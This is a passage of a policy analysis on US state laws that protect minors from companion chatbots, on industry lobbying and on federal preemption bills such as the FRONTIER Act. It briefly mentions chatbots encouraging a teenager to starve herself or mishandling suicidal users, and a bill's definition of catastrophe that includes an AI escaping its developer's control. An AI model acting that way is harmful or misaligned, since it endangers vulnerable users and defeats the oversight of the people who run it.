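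Critics feared that weak laws would make stronger ones less likely. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that legislators would "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected. By September, all six states except Arizona had companion chatbot laws, though not necessarily through these bills. None of those laws requires a test before release.

Colorado's bill, HB26-1263, drew the most opposition. Tech Oversight called it "a bill written by Google lobbyists" in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*. The bill's sponsors emphasized parental controls for young children, suicide-prevention resources and reports on how often chatbots detect suicidal behaviour, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in Healthcare Pass Committee*.

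Children's advocates were divided over Colorado's HB26-1263 at a Senate hearing on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) lists Cynthia Montoya, Juliana Peralta's mother, among the opponents, along with Mothers Against Media Addiction and several parents' groups. The Colorado PTA, the state's Boys & Girls Clubs and a coalition against sexual assault testified in favour, while a children's hospital asked for amendments. The summary lists no technology company among the witnesses. A spokesperson for the Tech Oversight Project had told Transformer that technology lobbyists use "proxy groups" to create the appearance of local support, but nothing in the record shows that the groups supporting the bill were acting for Google, and they may have preferred a modest law to none.

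Although industry groups found the law acceptable, it was more useful than its critics expected. It requires companies to estimate users' ages, and it led to the attorney general's draft rules on testing.

### Model bills from advocacy groups

Advocacy groups also draft state legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that more than 70 organizations have endorsed the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model bill from the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay. Winters and colleagues wrote it with recent industry lawsuits in mind and tried to make it withstand constitutional challenges, so industry pressure can shape a bill before a legislator introduces it.

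Supplying a legislator with text is ordinary lobbying, whoever does it, and legislators with small staffs often need the help. The public's ability to see who wrote the text matters more. The People-First bill lists its authors' names and email addresses, but nobody has publicly claimed authorship of the provisions that appeared in the six state bills.

### Money in elections

AI companies and investors have also put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta created its own committees and gave $20 million in 2025 to one for state races in California. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action,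 which supports AI safeguards.

Each of these sums is far larger than the lobbying expenses that the trade groups disclosed in Sacramento, but very little of the money is tied to chatbots. Candidates win or lose for many reasons, so a committee's success in one race would be weak evidence of how voters or legislators view testing chatbots for harms to minors.

There is some evidence from New York that political pressure doesn't easily deter legislators from regulating chatbots to protect children. Leading the Future, a well-funded political committee, chose Alex Bores, a state assembly member running for Congress, as its first target, mainly because of his bill on the most powerful AI models. Bores also sponsored the Assembly version of New York's chatbot law, which the legislature passed unanimously. Opposing a bill to protect children from chatbots may be politically riskier than angering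 the committee.

Companies that can't stop such bills in state legislatures can try Congress instead. Leading the Future favours a single national standard for AI, which could displace state testing rules, even those that passed with no opposing votes.

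## Would federal preemption remove the state rules?

As of December 2026, no federal law overrides the state chatbot laws, but Congress has considered proposals that would. A moratorium the House passed in 2025 would have stopped California from enforcing Adam's Law for ten years. The FRONTIER Act, now the leading federal bill on state AI laws, would leave Adam's Law intact.

The federal government can preempt a state law only through an act of Congress or a valid rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to make it. A president can't preempt state law by executive order, although an order can put pressure on states in other ways.

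### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, by a single vote, that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. It exempted criminal laws and general laws that treated AI like any other technology, but it had no exception for protecting children. California could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot, but it couldn't have enforced a civil law written specifically for chatbots.

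In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium that spared state child-safety laws, unless a law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children. Her worry was reasonable, because a company could have argued that almost any test that delayed a release was an undue burden. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

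That November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). President Trump supported the idea, saying the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congress left preemption out of the defence bill too.

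### What the executive order can and can't do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also asked federal agencies to look for ways to use their existing powers to override state laws.

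The order binds only federal officials, so California can enforce Adam's Law unless a court blocks it for a legal reason other than the order itself. The task force could argue that a state law violates the First Amendment or unconstitutionally burdens interstate trade. The trade argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. Adam's Law similarly regulates what companies offer to people in California, wherever the companies are based.

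The threat to withhold money is also open to legal challenge, because a federal agency can put conditions on a grant only if Congress has allowed them. But state legislators may have to vote on a bill long before a court decides whether a condition is legal. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation. The Commerce Department had meanwhile missed its 90-day deadline for listing the laws it considered onerous. The delay may have made the threat more effective, since legislators couldn't check whether a bill would put their state's money at risk.

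Lawsuits can also affect state rules before a court decides them. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which mainly concerned automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. According to EPIC, the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason, because the governor had had doubts about the law since he signed it. The state enacted its chatbot law the same month.

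The FTC took a different approach in July, when it proposed a policy statement that also deals with steering a chatbot's answers. The statement describes a law like Colorado's original AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law but doesn't have the force of a rule, so courts would decide whether a conflict exists. The FTC would have trouble finding a conflict with Adam's Law, because a company can write a risk assessment without deceiving anybody.

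Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz introduced a bill in March 2026 to repeal the order (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*), but Trump could veto the bill.

### Did the exception for child safety hold?

The order's exception for child safety only bars the president's advisers from recommending a federal law that would preempt otherwise lawful state protections for children. It doesn't prevent the task force from suing over a state child safety law, or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous.

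Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for protecting children and preventing catastrophes. In February 2026 the White House told leaders of the Utah Senate that it categorically opposed the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill failed. By calling the bill unfixable, the administration also rejected a version limited to child safety, though it could argue that it objected only to the rules on catastrophes.

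White House officials also reportedly pressed legislators in Tennessee and Missouri over AI bills. A Tennessee bill on child safety plans failed, though the state passed two narrower chatbot laws in 2026. Missouri has no companion chatbot law. It's hard to tell how much the pressure mattered in either state, because most of the year's chatbot bills didn't become law.

Laws that deal only with how chatbots treat users have fared better. Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, all with Republican governors, have enacted them. The Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued over any state's chatbot law. The exception seems to have protected narrow chatbot laws but not bills that combine child safety with rules for the most powerful models. A legislator who wants companies to test chatbots for harm to minors would therefore be wise to put the requirement in a separate bill.

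### Two proposals in March 2026

Senator Blackburn released an almost 300-page draft of the Trump America AI Act on March 18, 2026. It would override some state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI developers and set rules for chatbots used by minors, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Blackburn had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier because it offered children too little protection in return, and she tried to add the missing protections in her draft.

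Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* says the draft's savings clause, which lists what the federal law would leave in place, might preserve many generally applicable state laws. The clause would help Adam's Law less, because that law applies only to companion chatbots. The law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* says the draft was unlikely to advance as written.

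Two days after Blackburn's draft, the White House published its own framework for Congress. The White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and listed protecting children first among its seven priorities. But the framework gave state child-safety laws less protection than the executive order had. In it, the White House asked Congress to preserve *generally applicable* state laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, and to stop states from regulating AI development.

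The change in wording could matter a great deal. If Congress followed the framework closely, California could still prosecute someone who used AI to make sexual images of a child, but it might not be able to require the maker of Pip, the hypothetical companion chatbot, to assess Pip's risks before release.

### The offer to trade, and the Obernolte–Trahan bills

Stan reported that in June 2026 the White House offered to support federal online safety laws in exchange for a block on state AI laws. Such a deal could have given some protection to children in the 38 states without a companion chatbot law. But the federal chatbot bills that had advanced furthest, the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act, don't require companies to test chatbots before release. Children in California might have lost the country's only mandatory risk assessment for companion chatbots and received parental controls instead.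 No deal had become law by December.

At about the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, shows that these duties concerned catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they would not have covered a chatbot that encourages a teenager to starve herself.

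Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat also undercut it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI approved of the safety framework but concluded that the bill as written would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause.

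Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party. It kept the rules on catastrophic risk but limited preemption to state laws on the same subject. The House sent it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control on January 3, 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

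Trahan is already rewriting it, and on November 19 she published a summary that calls for "floor preemption", which would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones. The Associated Press reports in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Senate Democrats are debating how to set limits on AI quickly, and that one senator has proposed a select committee on the subject.

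A broad ban on state AI laws now looks much less likely, but Democrats can't pass a federal standard alone, because Trump can veto a bill and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Jung argued in June, when Republicans controlled both chambers, that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise, and it still does. Trump wants one national standard, while Trahan wants to protect stronger state laws. They might agree on a narrow bill about catastrophic risks, or they might not reach an agreement.

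Republicans could still try to attach preemption to a bill that Congress must pass before January 3. They failed twice in 2025 while they controlled both chambers, so a last-minute success would be surprising.

### How a clause's wording decides its reach

Suppose Congress required chatbots to tell minors once an hour that they are talking to an AI, and required nothing else. The effect on Adam's Law would depend on the preemption clause that came with this rule:

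- **"Relates to":** If states couldn't enforce any law that relates to chatbots, California would lose almost everything. Courts have often read these words broadly. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on airline fares stopped states from policing how airlines advertised them. A House version of the Kids Online Safety Act used "relates to" in December 2025.
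- **Same subject matter:** California would lose its own rule on AI disclosures. It would keep the risk assessment, unless a court defined the subject as chatbot safety in general.
- **Conflict only:** California would keep nearly all of Adam's Law, because a company can give an hourly reminder and also assess its chatbot. The federal children's privacy law bars only "inconsistent" state rules, and in *Jones v. Google* the Ninth Circuit let families bring state claims over conduct that the federal law also prohibits.
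- **Floor:** California could keep the assessment and could also require a reminder every half hour.
- **Ceiling:** California couldn't require more frequent reminders. It would lose the assessment too if the ceiling covered chatbot safety as a whole.
- **Model development:** California could still regulate how chatbots treat minors, but not how companies train the underlying models.

What the clause covers can therefore matter as much as whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A ceiling that applies only to AI disclosures would do less damage to Adam's Law than a vague ban on regulating AI development. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". He was right about rules on model development, but the draft left states free to regulate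 many uses of AI.

A floor requires someone to decide which law is more protective, which can be difficult. Suppose a federal law required an outside audit every year but no assessment before release. California requires audits every two years and an assessment before release, so each law would be stricter on one point. If a court compared the laws duty by duty, California could keep its assessment while companies followed the federal schedule for audits. If it compared them as a whole, nobody could predict the result. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by requiring courts to compare individual duties.

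### Adam's Law under three federal texts

The table applies three federal texts to Adam's Law. The results for the Great American AI Act are the least certain.

| Part of Adam's Law | 2025 House moratorium | Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Unenforceable for ten years | Probably survives, with a dispute over new models | Survives |
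| Limits on memory, time and harmful replies | Unenforceable for ten years | Probably survive | Survive |
| Independent audits | Unenforceable for ten years | Probably survive, with a dispute over audits before launch | Survive |
| Families' right to sue under the law | Unenforceable for ten years | Probably survives | Survives |

The moratorium would have blocked Adam's Law, because the law regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems. The exception for general laws wouldn't have applied, because California doesn't require a similar assessment for comparable products without AI. Families could probably still have sued for ordinary negligence.

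The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of it, and incident reporting. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or escaping a developer's control. A chatbot that harmed 60 teenagers in 60 separate conversations would not meet this definition.

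Adam's Law would have a second protection, because the bill expressly preserves state laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors from harms arising from" the use of AI. The bill's examples include rules on sexual content, self-harm and parental controls. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all concern the most powerful AI models, as the kind of law the sponsors want to displace.

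Another exception in the bill lets states regulate companies that deploy AI, provided the states impose no duties on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". That condition does not apply to the exception for protecting minors. It limits only the exception for deployment rules, though read alone it might seem to rule out a test before release.

Part of the incident-reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents" without expressly limiting them to catastrophic risks, and one of its examples is the "material failure of a safety mitigation". A state law requiring developers to report every conversation in which a chatbot mishandled an adult's suicidal thoughts might therefore face a preemption challenge. If the same law covered only minors, the exception would protect it.

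### Is a test before release part of development?

The June draft would have preempted state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, which it defined as activity before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's office said states could still regulate activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including offering products that contain it. A risk assessment is hard to classify under these definitions because a company writes it before release but has to do so only if it wants to offer a chatbot to minors.

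Pip's maker would have little chance of avoiding the assessment. It built Pip on a model licensed from OpenAI, which had already released the model to business customers. By the time Pip's maker assessed the finished chatbot, the model would already have been deployed, and the company would be preparing a product that uses it.

OpenAI would have a better argument about ChatGPT. If it planned to release a new model and put it into ChatGPT on the same day, it would have to finish the assessment before deploying the model. If the assessment showed that the model handled self-harm badly, OpenAI might have to retrain it. The company could then argue that California was regulating development in practice.

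The sponsors' examples would give that argument some support. Trahan's office listed part of California's SB 942 among the laws that "specifically regulate AI model development". SB 942 requires companies to mark images, audio and video made with AI. If marking a finished picture counts as development, a company could argue that testing a finished reply does too.

California would answer that OpenAI can develop and release any model without this assessment, as long as it doesn't offer minors a companion chatbot based on that model. The state would probably win, because the draft covered only laws that *specifically* regulate development, and Adam's Law doesn't apply to a model used only for writing code. DLA Piper also concluded that laws regulating companion bots would remain unaffected.

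The Future of Life Institute's certification bill would be more vulnerable to preemption. It would delay releases to adults too and could require a new evaluation after the underlying model changes, so a company could more plausibly argue that it regulates the model itself.

A state could draft its law to reduce the risk of preemption. The law could forbid companies to offer a chatbot to minors without test results, require tests of the finished product rather than the model, and let companies choose how to fix any problems.

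### The arguments for one national rule

Supporters of preemption most often mention the cost of following different state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) argues that a uniform standard would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", but it doesn't estimate what a patchwork would cost. There appears to be no reliable public estimate for chatbot rules.

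A rough calculation suggests that repeated testing would burden small companies but not large ones. An automated test with clinician review would cost about $14,000, so twelve separate state tests would cost about $170,000 per release. If the states accepted the same conversations and test results, the cost would stay close to $14,000. Companies don't yet face this duplication because only California requires even an assessment.

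Other differences between states may cost companies more. California and New York, for example, set different limits on what a chatbot may remember about a 16-year-old. A company can follow the stricter rule everywhere, but it has to pay a lawyer to work out which rule is stricter for each feature. States may also require different replies. Oregon requires further help for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, while New York restricts replies that might heighten a minor's emotions. The companies have a good case for coordination here, although states could solve much of the problem by agreeing on definitions and accepting one another's tests.

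A second argument for preemption is that chatbots operate in a national market. If a company builds one version for the whole country, California's rules affect teenagers in Texas, whose parents had no vote on them. But the company chooses to sell a single version, and California regulates only what it offers to Californians. Congress also found a compromise for cars in the Clean Air Act, which lets California seek permission to set stricter emission standards than the federal ones and lets other states copy them. Carmakers therefore have to meet at most two standards. A similar arrangement for chatbots would give companies more certainty without limiting every state to the federal minimum.

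Supporters of preemption also warn that state rules could slow American companies in competing with China. This argument is more convincing for rules that restrict how companies train powerful models than for tests of how a chatbot talks to a 13-year-old. Even twelve separate tests would cost less than 0.02% of the $1 billion in AI spending that the FRONTIER Act uses to define a large developer. If a state requires certification, a delay of several months could be a bigger problem than the expense, but this objection doesn't apply to an assessment a company can complete itself.

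In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services that included protections for minors and a safety assessment at launch. American companies therefore wouldn't necessarily gain an advantage over Chinese ones if Congress removed the state rules.

### The arguments for leaving states free to act

The main objection to preemption is that Congress might remove state protections without replacing them. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* argued that the June draft would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections. The criticism of Congress is accurate for chatbots and minors, because no federal law requires companies to look for dangers before release.

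Supporters of a national rule can reply that Congress could pass preemption and federal protections together, as Blackburn proposed. That would answer the objection if the federal protections were at least as strong as the state rules they replaced. The federal law would need its own requirement to test or assess chatbots before release. If Congress preempted the state rules and only promised to write federal ones later, children would be unprotected in the meantime, possibly for years.

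States also act faster than Congress. New York's first companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025, and eleven more states had passed laws by the following September, while Congress had passed none. Their speed has led to mistakes, such as California's six-month gap in the rules on break reminders and New York's overly broad ban on emotional replies. But states can also correct mistakes quickly. California replaced much of its 2025 law within a year, while a flawed federal ceiling would stay in force until Congress agreed to change it.

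The June draft addressed this problem by ending preemption after three years, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to stay engaged. But three years is a long time for this technology.

Finally, states can try different rules and learn which work. From 2027, California will require assessments, New York will ban certain replies, and Colorado will collect reports on crisis protocols. Researchers could open accounts as 14-year-olds in each state and compare how the same chatbot responds. This would give Congress useful evidence that no one could collect if a national rule were adopted now.

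Comparing states with different rules may be less informative than it sounds, because companies might use the same settings in every state. Researchers would then have no differences between states to measure, though they could still compare chatbots before and after the laws took effect. California's assessments will also stay private, so outsiders won't be able to see which testing methods found the most problems. States would learn much more from one another if they required companies to publish their results.

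A federal law could require a basic test before release and still let states such as California or New York require more. This would protect children in states with no chatbot law, but companies would get less than they want because they would still have to follow different state rules.
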